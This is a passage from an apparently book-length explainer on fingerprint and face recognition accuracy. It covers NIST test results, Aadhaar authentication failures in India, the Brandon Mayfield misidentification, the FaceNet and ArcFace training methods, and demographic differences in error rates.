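The miss rate varies fifteenfold with the choice of prints, probably in part because of selection. A print only counts as solved once somebody has found its source, sometimes using matching software, so the hardest prints never get into a set of solved cases. The experiment's organisers knew who had taken part, so their set also includes prints that no search would have solved. Certified examiners had still judged all 2,272 good enough to search. The last row is therefore the better guide to new cases, although prints left in an experiment may differ from those left in a burglary.

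Software has become much better at matching the military prints. Fiumara (2025), in *Friction Ridge Technology Evaluations at NIST*, compared companies' first submissions with their latest ones, with false matches allowed in 1% of searches. NEC's miss rate fell from 62% to 17%, and the French company IDEMIA's fell from 17% to 6%. Another company's algorithm missed 95%, so the choice of supplier matters far more for crime-scene prints than for clean ones.

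### Do a person's fingers resemble one another?

In 2024 a group led by Gabe Guo, then an undergraduate at Columbia University, trained a pair of identical networks to judge whether prints from two different fingers belonged to one person. Their study, *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning* (Guo, Ray and colleagues, 2024), drew wide attention. The basic design resembles Baldi and Chauvin's, since the same filters process both prints and the program compares the results. The networks were right 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, according to Live Science's *Forensic scientists have a new fingerprint-matching tool in their arsenal*.

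The networks mainly used the direction of the ridges near the centre of the finger. When Guo and colleagues gave them only the minutiae, they did barely better than chance. This is reassuring for ordinary matching, since it means the features examiners rely on differ between one person's fingers. The study found that prints from one person's fingers resemble each other, but it found no evidence that two fingers share a print.

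Simon Cole, who studies the history of fingerprinting at the University of California, Irvine, objected that experts had long known of the likeness between one person's fingers, and that police usually take all ten prints anyway, so the method would have "rare and limited use". The biometrics researcher Arun Ross told Communications of the ACM that anyone who picks the right features can make two unrelated people's prints look alike. The FBI's card files had already shown that one person's fingers tend to share pattern types, but Guo and colleagues partly answer the objection that the likeness was already known by correctly matching fingers of different types.

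Their suggestion that the method could cut a list of 1,000 suspects to about 40 is weaker. They calculated this from the share of flagged people who would be the right one, which leaves out cases where the networks never flag the right person. With a single print from each scene and 77% accuracy on both same-person and different-person pairs, the networks would flag about 230 innocent people out of 1,000 and miss the culprit in nearly one case in four. They tested on 133 people in total. The team agrees that the method is not accurate enough for court.

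### Older people, small children and phones

Skin becomes drier and less elastic with age, and the ridges flatten, so a scanner picks up less detail. *What If My Face Gets Scanned Without Consent* (2026), a study of older adults who pay by biometrics, cites earlier studies of this problem. One found that print quality drops markedly from the age of 70, to the lowest of any age group. Another found that the scores of genuine matches tend to fall as a person gets older. Researchers testing prints taken up to 21 years apart found that recognition got worse with time, so an old stored print makes an older person even harder to recognize.

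One mobile fingerprint system had an equal error rate of 30.4% to 35.8% for older users. At the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal, it rejected about a third of genuine users and accepted about a third of impostors. The study compares this with 95.7% accuracy for younger users, but that figure comes from a different system and a different measure. An error rate above 30% suggests a poor system as well as fingerprints that were hard to read, so the gap due to age alone could be much smaller.

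Manual work also wears ridges down, but those figures are broken down by age, not occupation. Fingerprint recognition is most likely to fail for old people who have done manual work all their lives, and averages by age understate their failure rate.

Small children have the opposite problem because their ridges are fine and closely packed. Their fingers also grow between scans, and toddlers tend to move during scanning. Real prints are scarce, so researchers make artificial ones. *Synthetic Fingerprints for Children Under Four* (2026) reports that a network reproduced the younger children's mix of pattern types better when the researchers grouped real prints by measured structure instead of by age. For the older children, it made too many whorls with either grouping. Further training improved the mix but also produced more prints that matched those of real children, so the researchers used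 an earlier version of the network. Error rates measured on such artificial prints are only a rough guide to how well a clinic's scanner would work.

Phones have small sensors that see only part of a finger, so a phone typically stores many partial images and compares each unlock attempt with all of them. In an invented example, a phone stores ten partial images for each of two fingers, allows five attempts, and has a false match rate of one in 10,000 per comparison. A stranger then gets 100 comparisons and, if they are independent, has about a 1% chance of getting in. Guo and colleagues note that partial prints of different people share features that an attacker can exploit. In 2018 a group that included Ross generated artificial "master prints" designed for this kind of attack.

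Elham Tabassi of NIST told Communications of the ACM that phone makers may also set the threshold low, to spare owners the annoyance of being refused. This helps older people, who would otherwise be refused more often, but makes the phone somewhat less secure. A phone also accepts a PIN when it rejects a fingerprint.

### Failed fingerprint checks in India

Poor people in India have often had no such fallback. Since 2009 the Indian government has collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs for Aadhaar, its national identity system, and shops that distribute subsidised food check customers' fingerprints against it. The customer gives an Aadhaar number first, so this is verification.

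The Wire's *Digital exclusion poor elderly face the brunt of Aadhaar based authentication errors* describes a woman named Oram whose fingers had bent with age, so she could not lay them flat on the scanner. After the check failed, she went without food rations and her pension for the last 16 months of her life, although she had tried to enrol again. Frontline's *Regime of rejection* reports on Kesi Devi, a villager in Rajasthan whom a shop repeatedly turned away over her biometrics.

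*Aadhaar authentication failure in the public distribution system of Andhra Pradesh*, a study of one state's ration shops, found that biometric mismatch caused about 92% of authentication failures, so bad network connections were not the main cause there. The figure does not show how often authentication failed. The number of failures in each sub-district did not closely follow the number of ration cards. Likely causes include dirt on the finger or scanner and careless collection of fingerprints, and the number of people with worn fingers may also vary from place to place.

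Some refusals have nothing to do with fingerprints, so better scanners would not prevent them. *Aadhaar Failures* reports that Sanni Tuti's card would not link to the ration database because of a misspelt name, and that Dukhni Devi was still waiting 13 months after handing in her papers. The study also notes that people enrolled under an exception because they lacked usable fingerprints have no obvious way to pass a fingerprint check afterwards.

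The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, accepts in *Will I be denied my entitlements* that poor fingerprint quality is a known limit of its checks, and says that service providers must have another way to identify people. In The Hindu's *Aadhaar not liable for denial of benefits, says UIDAI chief* (2017), the authority's head, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, said the law protects people with worn fingerprints and puts the responsibility on the agency handing out the benefit. UIDAI issued a circular on exceptions in October 2017, and that December the government wrote to departments to say they could add iris scanners.

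The official position is that nobody should be refused food because a fingerprint check failed. Critics say that people still are. Both can be true, because the exception depends on the shopkeeper following it and the customer knowing to insist. UIDAI cannot say how often the rule is broken, and told parliament that any details of refused benefits would be with the ministries concerned. According to the Centre for Financial Accountability, the Supreme Court has held that nobody entitled to benefits should lose them on such grounds, but exclusion has continued. Biometric Update's *India's Supreme Court demands answers on Aadhaar biometrics and canceled rations cards* reported that in 2021 the court demanded a response from the government over cancelled ration cards.

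### The Brandon Mayfield case

A false match can do as much harm. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a digital image of the print abroad. The FBI's software searched millions of prints and returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. One examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, a second verified it, and a unit chief agreed.

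*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes the sequence of events. The Spanish police told the FBI on 13 April that their own comparison was negative. The FBI's examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident", and agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI, and Spain announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

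Daoud was not in the FBI's file, so all 20 candidates were wrong. The software had found the most similar prints, as its designers intended. In a file of millions, the most similar wrong print can be very similar, and it gets closer as the file grows and the search improves. Mayfield's print shared ten points with the one on the bag, in nearly the same places and with the same number of ridges between them.

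The Office of the Inspector General found that a more rigorous examination would still have caught the error. After finding ten similar points, the examiners began to see other features of Mayfield's print in blurred parts of the print on the bag. They ended up with at least 15 points, so the 12-point minimum that Spain and some other countries required would not have prevented the error. They also relied on tiny details such as pores, none of which matched Daoud's finger.

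Under FBI rules, a single difference between two prints rules out a match unless the examiner has a valid explanation. The whole upper left of the print differed from Mayfield's. The examiners decided that another touch, perhaps by another person, had left that part, although the ridges ran smoothly across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides. Each of their explanations was plausible alone, but together they required too many coincidences.

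Experts whom the FBI called in afterwards disagreed with the inspectors about some of the causes. Several blamed too much faith in the search software, but the first examiner had run at least seven other prints from the case through it without declaring a match. Some also thought that knowing the first examiner's answer had influenced the second. The inspectors found no compelling evidence of this, partly because the court's expert, who was under no pressure from colleagues, made the same mistake. That argument is weak because the court had asked the expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert also knew the earlier answer.

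Mayfield is a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The examiners knew neither fact when they made the match, but had learned both by the time the Spanish objected. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have reconsidered the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The inspectors concluded that these facts probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's confidence in its own staff.

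They recommended that examiners write down the features of a crime-scene print before looking at any candidate print, and that the laboratory adopt blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. They also asked the FBI to review earlier cases in which it had identified a suspect by running a single crime-scene print through the database.

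## What replaced the early face networks and how accurate face recognition is now

Current systems, like those of the 1990s, first find the face and then use a network to help decide whose it is. The methods for both steps have changed, although several of the early ideas survive.

### Rejecting easy windows first

Rowley's detector ran its networks on every window of a picture, and almost every window contained no face. Paul Viola of Mitsubishi Electric and Michael Jones of Compaq avoided most of that work with a chain of 38 tests called a cascade (*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones, 2001). Their detector drops a window as soon as it fails one test, so only windows that look very much like faces go through all 38.

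The tests use simple features instead of a neural network. A typical feature is the total brightness of one rectangle minus that of the rectangle beside it. The first feature that training selected compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually brighter.

To add up the pixels in a rectangle quickly, the program first builds a table in which each entry is the sum of all the pixels above and to the left of that point. The total for any rectangle is then the entry at its bottom right corner, minus the entries at the top right and bottom left, plus the one at the top left. This takes four lookups whatever the rectangle's size, so the program can search for bigger faces by enlarging the features, while Rowley's program had to shrink the picture repeatedly.

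Each test must keep nearly all the faces but can let through many windows without faces. Ten tests that each kept 99% of faces and 30% of other windows would together keep about 90% of the faces (0.99¹⁰) and about six in a million of the other windows (0.3¹⁰). In the journal version of the detector, the first test uses two features and rejects about half of the windows without faces, and the next uses ten features and rejects 80%. Viola and Jones found that the program computed an average of 8 of its 6,060 features per window.

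They tested it on the same 130 pictures that Rowley's team had used:

| False detections | Faces found by the cascade | Faces found by Rowley's networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 83.2% |
| 31 | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 95 | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| 167 | 93.9% | 90.1% |

Rowley's networks did better when there were few false detections, and the cascade did better otherwise. The cascade's big gain was in speed. It took 0.067 seconds for a picture of 384 by 288 pixels, about 15 times faster than Rowley's fastest system, which Viola and Jones tested using code he had given them. If that was his 7.2-second version, his more accurate two-network system was about 800 times slower than the cascade. The timing makes the cascade look a little better than it was, because Viola and Jones timed it on a coarse scan, while the detection rates in the 2001 paper come from a scan of four times as many windows. They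 said the coarse scan was only slightly less accurate.

They also kept Rowley's bootstrapping, which used a network's own false detections as training examples. They trained each test after the first on non-faces that all the earlier tests had wrongly accepted. For the later tests, they could search some 350 million windows for the few thousand that were still misclassified.

The cascade had weaknesses similar to those of Rowley's detector. It became unreliable when a head tilted more than about 15 degrees or turned more than about 45, and it usually failed if something covered the eyes. Strong light from behind the person also caused misses.

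During the 2010s, convolutional networks replaced the cascade in most new detectors. They run their filters over the whole picture once, so overlapping windows share the results, whereas Rowley's networks processed each window separately. They are also better at detecting turned and partly covered faces. Their training still uses a form of bootstrapping, called hard-example mining, which concentrates on the examples the network currently gets most wrong.

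### From names to embeddings

Lawrence and colleagues had proposed dropping their network's outputs and comparing the values in an earlier layer, to avoid retraining the network for each new person. At Facebook, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) did this in *DeepFace* with about a hundred times as many people. They trained a network with more than 120 million weights to name over 4,000 people in four million photographs, then used the layer below the outputs to describe any face, including those of people not in the training set.

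DeepFace correctly identified whether two photographs showed the same person for 97.35% of the test pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of mostly professional photographs of celebrities.

DeepFace learned to name people, and its makers had to hope that the same features would work for strangers. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network at Google on the comparison itself. It turns a face into 128 numbers whose squares add up to 1, so each face is a point on a sphere. Training takes three photographs at a time: an anchor a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else. The error for these three, the triplet loss, is

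```
loss = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)
```

where f(a) is the embedding of photograph a, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² is the squared distance between two embeddings, and α is a margin, which they set to 0.2. The loss is zero only when the other person is further from the anchor than the matching photograph is, by at least the margin.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and a length of 1, so every face lies on a circle. One photograph of Anna is at (1, 0), a second is at (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of Ben is at (0.8, −0.6). The squared distance between Anna's photographs is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, and the squared distance from her first photograph to Ben's is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. Ben's photograph is closer to Anna's first than her own second is, and with a margin of 0.2 the loss is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Training adjusts the weights to pull Anna's photographs together and push Ben's away.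 If her second photograph moves to (0.8, 0.6) and Ben's to (0.6, −0.8), the squared distances become 0.4 and 0.8, and the loss falls to zero.

Most random triplets already have a loss of zero and contribute nothing to training, so FaceNet also depends on hard examples. Schroff and colleagues looked for them within batches of about 1,800 faces, because searching the whole training set would have taken too long and turned up mostly mislabelled and badly taken photographs. Early in training, the hardest strangers could also make the network give every face the same embedding, which makes both distances zero and the loss only 0.2, less than the 0.6 in the example. The team therefore preferred strangers who were further away than the matching photograph but still inside the margin.

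FaceNet was trained on 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people and was right for 99.63% of the LFW pairs. That is about 22 errors in 6,000 pairs, and the team found that five of them were mistakes in the test's labels. Like the earlier ORL set of 40 people, LFW had become so easy that it could no longer separate good systems from better ones. Only 3,000 of its pairs show two different people, which is too few to show whether a system's false match rate is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

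### Training with a margin between people

The number of possible triplets grows explosively with the number of photographs. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, went back to one output per person, but only during training. Each person in the training set has a direction, and the network learns to point that person's photographs along it:

```
loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_j e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]
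```

Here θ_y is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the right person's direction, the θ_j are the angles to everyone else's, and the scale s is 64. The fraction is the softmax share that Lawrence and colleagues used to choose a name, except for the margin m of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The margin lowers the right person's score, so the network has to bring the embedding closer to that person's direction than it would need to just to get the name right.

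In two dimensions, suppose Anna's direction is 0 degrees, Ben's is 90, and a photograph of Anna lies at 40. The photograph is closer to Anna's direction, so the program already names it correctly. Without the margin, the loss would be about 0.0004, and training would hardly change anything. With the margin, the program treats the angle to Anna as 69 degrees and the angle to Ben as 50, and the loss is about 18. The photograph has to come within 31 degrees of Anna's direction before Anna scores higher than Ben. Photographs of Ben have to come equally close to his direction, which leaves an empty gap of about 29 degrees between the two groups.

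Deng and colleagues chose the margin by comparing scores on the same tests they then reported, including LFW. Lawrence's choice of map size had the same flaw, but it matters less here because varying the margin from 0.4 to 0.55 changed each score by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

One of their training sets had 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. Researchers collected such photographs from the web, usually without asking the people in them. After training, the program discards the directions and keeps only the part of the network that computes the embedding.

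### Why a newcomer needs only one photograph

A system of this kind adds a person by computing and storing one embedding. Suppose a trained system stores Anna's embedding as (1, 0) and reports a match when the squared distance is 1.1 or less. The network maps a photograph of a new colleague, Dina, to (−0.6, 0.8). The next day, it maps the door camera's image of her to (−0.8, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.08 to Dina's stored embedding and 3.6 to Anna's, so the door opens for Dina, although the network never trained on her face. A stranger at (0, −1) is 2.0 from Anna and 3.6 from Dina, so the system reports no match. The 1996 network chose one of its 40 people unless its confidence was low.

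This works because the network has seen enough people to learn which differences between photographs matter. More training images help, but the gains shrink. When Schroff and colleagues increased the training images for a smaller network from 2.6 million to 26 million, the share of genuine pairs it recognised rose from 76.3% to 85.1%. A further tenfold increase raised it only to 86.2%.

Embeddings also take little storage. At FaceNet's 128 bytes per face, embeddings for 12 million people fit in about 1.5 gigabytes. But embeddings from two separately trained networks are normally not comparable, so an operator who installs a better network has to process every stored photograph again. Schroff and colleagues showed that training the new network to be compatible with the old one can avoid this reprocessing.

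### Accuracy on good photographs

NIST (2018) found that face recognition accuracy improved far more between 2013 and 2018, when companies adopted convolutional networks, than between 2010 and 2013. NIST now accepts new algorithms continuously in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

More than 350 algorithms have taken part in the 1:1 test. In the March 2026 update, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th on pairs of border photographs. Its false non-match rate was 1.08% at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million comparisons. If 10,000 genuine travellers a day used gates with that error rate, about 108 would have to see an officer. FaceNet's best network had missed 10.6% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 1,000, a thousand times looser. Its test used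 more varied photographs, so not all of the difference comes from better algorithms.

Identification needs a much stricter threshold, since a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 12 false matches in every search of 12 million people, the size of the gallery in NIST's largest mugshot test. In February 2023, an algorithm from IDEMIA found 99.88% of the people searched for in that test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

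The ranking has changed since then, but the leaders are close. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in every mugshot test, including one with 12 million people. It also said its errors in searching border photographs against visa portraits had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. IDEMIA gave no error rates, and a 40% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 6% or from 0.2% to 0.12%. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported the same month that the gaps between companies were narrowing.

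Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* gives the company ROC a miss rate of just below 0.001% in a gallery of 1.6 million. This is probably a misreading of the decimal 0.001, which is 0.1%, because the published rate would be over a hundred times better than the 0.12% that IDEMIA's algorithm missed in 2023.

The rate also depends on whether a person reviews the results. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the search often put the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match. A detective reading the list could still find that person, but an automatic gate with a strict threshold would reject the match, so the same software could miss far more people there.

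These results also come from selected algorithms. NIST tests prototypes that companies choose to send, and a police force may be running an older version. Since at least 2019, developers have had to do well on the 1:1 test before entering the 1:N test, and in October 2026 NIST set a new minimum accuracy for entry (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

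### Turned, small and blurred faces

All the NIST figures above come from photographs of people who were facing a camera and knew it was there. Visa portraits are the best case, taken with a dedicated camera, staff present, good exposure and no glasses. Border photographs vary more in head position, cropping and exposure. Other sets contain pictures from self-service kiosks and webcams, and NIST also tested algorithms on 200,000 side views and 2.5 million pictures by press and amateur photographers.

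The error rates of FaceNet and ArcFace on easy and hard tests show how much the kind of picture matters. The rates below are the share of pairs of pictures that each network classified wrongly. This version of ArcFace was trained on only half a million photographs, so current products should do better on all three of its tests.

| Network | Pairs to compare | Error |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | Celebrity photographs (LFW) | 0.37% |
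| FaceNet | Clips from YouTube videos | 4.88% |
| ArcFace | Celebrity photographs (LFW) | 0.47% |
| ArcFace | One face from the front, one in profile | 4.44% |
| ArcFace | Photographs 30 years apart | 4.85% |

Errors were about 13 times as common on video as on photographs, and about ten times as common for faces in profile. A turned head hides half of the face and changes the outline of the rest. NIST tests portraits turned by 45 degrees or more in a separate 1:1 category, and companies rank differently there. ROC's algorithm came fourth on mugshots in March 2026 but 14th on turned heads.

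Surveillance stills usually combine several problems, since nobody poses for a ceiling camera and the face may fill only a small part of the frame. Schroff and colleagues measured the effect of size alone by shrinking the same test pictures. These are the shares of genuine pairs that FaceNet recognised at a false match rate of one in 1,000:

| Face size in pixels | Recognised |
|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 86.4% |
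| 160 × 160 | 85.7% |
| 120 × 120 | 84.5% |
| 80 × 80 | 79.5% |
| 40 × 40 | 37.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed for faces down to 120 pixels wide, then dropped sharply. The network had trained on faces 220 pixels wide, and the team expected training on smaller ones to help, though training cannot restore detail that the camera did not record. File compression did similar damage, but only at the lowest quality settings.

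Some operators screen out poor photographs with software that scores image quality. This screening has become less reliable as face matching has improved. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that low scores did not always lead to failed matches in tests by NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. A strict quality filter can therefore turn away people whom the system would have recognised.

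### Ageing, masks and twins

Some errors remain even on good portraits. In 2019, NIST attributed most of them to ageing over many years, facial injuries and poor images. A passport photograph can be ten years old and a mugshot much older, and NIST's 1:1 test has a separate category for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. A newer photograph solves the problem for a passport holder, but the police can't update a mugshot of someone they have not arrested again.

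Masks make face recognition harder by hiding the nose and mouth. In July 2020 NIST drew masks digitally on photographs and tested 89 algorithms developed before the pandemic. The best ones failed to match about 5% of masked faces to unmasked photographs of the same people, compared with about 0.3% without masks. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed 20% to 50% of the time. False matches did not become more common, so the main effect was that more people would be wrongly refused. Developers then trained on masked faces and recovered much of the lost accuracy, since the eyes and brows still carry a good deal of information.

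Identical twins cause the opposite error. NIST (2022) found that most algorithms in its 1:1 evaluation can't tell identical twins apart at ordinary thresholds, and that they also confuse many fraternal twins of the same sex. The embeddings of two such people are about as close together as those of two photographs of one person. A threshold strict enough to separate the twins would also refuse many genuine users, so a phone or a border gate needs some other check, such as a PIN or a fingerprint, which differs in its details between twins.

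### Presented images and blended photographs

All these tests rely on genuine photographs of the person at the camera. But someone can try to deceive a system by presenting a photograph, screen image or mask of another person's face. They can also blend two people's portraits into one passport photograph that resembles both, so that either might pass a check against it.

Better recognition does not remove these problems, because the embedding describes whose face an image resembles, not whether the face is real. NIST evaluates attack detection separately. For both presented images and blended photographs, it measures the share of attacks that the software misses and the share of honest pictures that it wrongly flags. Detectors for blended photographs tend to do much worse on blends made with software not represented in their training data. Comparing the passport photograph with a new one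 taken at the border gives the detector more information.

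## How much face recognition errors differ between groups of people

Software can do worse on one group than its overall error rate suggests, as PCASYS did on tented arches. Before deep learning became the main approach to face recognition, researchers had begun to look at whether its error rates differed by sex, age and origin.

### Early measurements

Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues (2011), in *An other-race effect for face recognition algorithms*, used algorithms that companies and universities had entered in a 2006 US government test. They combined the scores of the East Asian algorithms and, separately, those of the Western ones. At strict thresholds, the East Asian combination was better at recognising East Asian faces and the Western one was better at recognising white faces. The developers had probably trained on faces from their own regions, but Phillips and colleagues did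 not know which photographs they had used.

Brendan Klare, Anil Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, tested six algorithms on mugshots sorted by sex, age and race (black, white or Hispanic). Three were commercial products, two used fixed rules with no training, and one learned from examples. The commercial products and the two untrained methods were all less accurate on women, on black people and on people aged 18 to 30. Because the untrained methods also showed these differences, unbalanced training data cannot explain the whole gap. The study set a separate threshold for each group, so it measured differences only in missed matches.

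### Gender Shades

The study that brought the subject to public attention did not test face recognition at all. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from one photograph. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and graded each person's skin on a six-step scale that dermatologists use. They counted the three lightest steps as lighter skin and the other three as darker. These are the shares of people whose sex each service got wrong:

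| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

An error rate of 35% is very poor, since a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. About 270 of the people were darker-skinned women, enough to rule out chance as the reason for such large gaps. IBM's overall error rate was about 12%, and that figure alone would not reveal the 35% rate for darker-skinned women.

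The software did not compare photographs or identify anyone, so none of these figures is a false match rate or a false non-match rate. The 35% does not show how often a police search or a passport gate makes mistakes.

### Finding the face

A recognition system also fails if it never finds the face. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), Samuel Dooley, Tom Goldstein and John Dickerson tested face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They ran each service on ordinary photographs and on copies with added noise, blur and other damage, and counted how often the results changed. Errors were generally more common for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine, and for photographs taken in dim light.

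Error rates were higher for women in *Gender Shades* but higher for men in the detection study, so a gap in one task does not reliably predict the gap in another. The detection study also treated each service's result on the undamaged photograph as correct, so a face that the service missed in both versions did not count as an error. The results therefore measure how well detection withstands damage to a photograph, but not how often it fails on undamaged ones.

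### NIST's 2019 study

Most of the evidence on recognition itself comes from NIST's 2019 study, in which Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and pictures taken at the border. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the rest, the team used country of birth instead and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

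False match rates, with their tenfold and hundredfold gaps, varied much more than false non-match rates, which usually differed by a factor of less than three. Which groups did worst depended on the photographs:

| Photographs | Error | Higher for | Lowest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application portraits | False matches | People from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia | Eastern Europeans |
| Mugshots | False matches | American Indians most, then African Americans and Asians | White people |
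| Mugshots | False non-matches | Asians and American Indians | White people and African Americans |
| Border photographs | False non-matches | People born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older ones | Not reported |

On mugshots, African Americans had more false matches than white people but not more false non-matches, as happens when all of a group's similarity scores are somewhat high. Asians and American Indians had more of both errors, so changing the threshold for these groups could not bring both error rates down to those of white people.

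Women had more false matches than men with nearly every algorithm and set of photographs, though this gap was smaller than the one between regions. False match rates were also higher for children and old people than for the middle-aged. Several algorithms from China reversed the regional pattern and had low false match rates on East Asian faces. NIST called this an encouraging sign that more varied training data might help, but stressed that the study had not looked into causes.

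The team also tested searches. An annex, NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), describes three experiments with mugshots of people aged about 20 to 40. One gallery held 800,000 black men and 800,000 white men, another held equal numbers of white men and white women, and a third held equal numbers of black men and black women. The experiments thus compared groups by race or sex, one at a time, and the equal numbers meant that no group had more false matches merely because it had more people in the gallery. NIST set the threshold using white men and applied it to everyone else.

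False positives in these searches were more common for African American women. But some highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. According to NIST, the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

### One algorithm, from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 72

In a talk in June 2026, Grother showed how far the false match rate of a single algorithm can range. The company Innovatrics had submitted it in March 2023, and NIST had set its threshold to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. All of these pairs were strangers of the same sex and age group, born in the same country:

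| Pairs of strangers | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Ghanaian men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 1,550 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

If older Nigerian women each tried to pass a gate with another older Nigerian woman's passport, about one in 72 would succeed, over 200 times the rate for young Polish men. Age, sex and origin all add to the gap, so splitting people only by race understates the error rate for the worst-affected group. When a young Polish man was compared with a young Ghanaian man, the false match rate was around one in a million or lower. Nearly all the false matches were between people of similar origin.

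Grother also found that the most accurate algorithm had these differences, using one that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020 as the example. Its false match rate for Indian women over 65 was about 1 in 150. Some Chinese algorithms still do well on Chinese faces, as they did in 2019.

False non-matches differ less between groups, with teenagers as the main exception. Grother also describes an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024, which searched a gallery of 1.6 million people. When the stored photograph showed a young teenager and the new one was taken ten years later, the search missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Adults aged 30 to 60 were the easiest to recognise. Some other companies' algorithms did much better on teenagers. Apart from the teenage years, men were easier to recognise than women.

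### NIST's search test with eight groups

NIST now publishes search results by group for each new algorithm. The gallery contains 727,975 border photographs of 349,746 adults. The searches use 858,098 higher-quality portraits from application offices. Some show people who are in the gallery, and others show people who are not.

The eight groups are the men and women of four regions: East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST has no record of these people's ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead. It picked countries with little recent migration between continents, which excludes the United States, Britain and France. The test therefore has no separate groups for black Americans or British Asians. Each region also includes peoples who may look different from one another, and Nigeria alone has several large ethnic groups.

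Country of birth can also be linked to other differences. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a Security Industry Association article about the 2019 study, reports that one of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for Somalis and 0.07% for Ethiopians, although the two countries' ethnic majorities are closely related. The association, an American trade body, suspected differences in how the photographs were taken, or errors in the records. If one person appears in the files under two names, for example, a correct match counts as a false one.

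For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the gallery return somebody. It then applies that threshold to the other groups. The agency highlights three cases, each from a different row of the results, without naming the algorithms in its text:

| Highlighted case | False positive identification rate | What that means per 1,000 searches |
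|---|---|---|
| East Asian women | About 200 times that of East European women | About 400 false alarms |
| West African women | About 19 times | About 38 |
| Most affected group, most even case | At most 3 times | At most 6 |

An operator who had tested the first of these systems only on East Europeans would expect two false alarms per 1,000 searches, but would get 400 per 1,000 for East Asian women.

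NIST warns that these ratios do not carry over to other galleries, because a person has more chances of a false match when the gallery holds more people like them. The test gallery has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and only 10,675 West African women. Dividing each false positive rate by the size of the group gives a rough rate per comparison. The 200-fold gap for East Asian women then shrinks to about 60-fold, because they had 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as East European women. The 19-fold gap for West African women grows to about 50-fold, because they had far fewer chances. After this correction, the two algorithms look quite similar.

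The correction works only for algorithms that search by comparing a face with each stored face separately. Some algorithms use other methods, and a few keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. Buyers of these algorithms need search tests on a gallery like their own.

These gaps remained in 2026. One algorithm in Grother's June talk returned a false match in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

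### Putting the gap into one number

NIST's comparison of 1:1 algorithms, last updated in March 2025, splits people into five regions, five age groups and two sexes. That gives 50 false match rates per algorithm, too many for a buyer to compare by eye, so NIST also publishes summary measures. The simplest divides the highest group's rate by the lowest group's. Another divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of the rates, which for four groups is the fourth root of their product.

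The third measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. In its usual form it is

```
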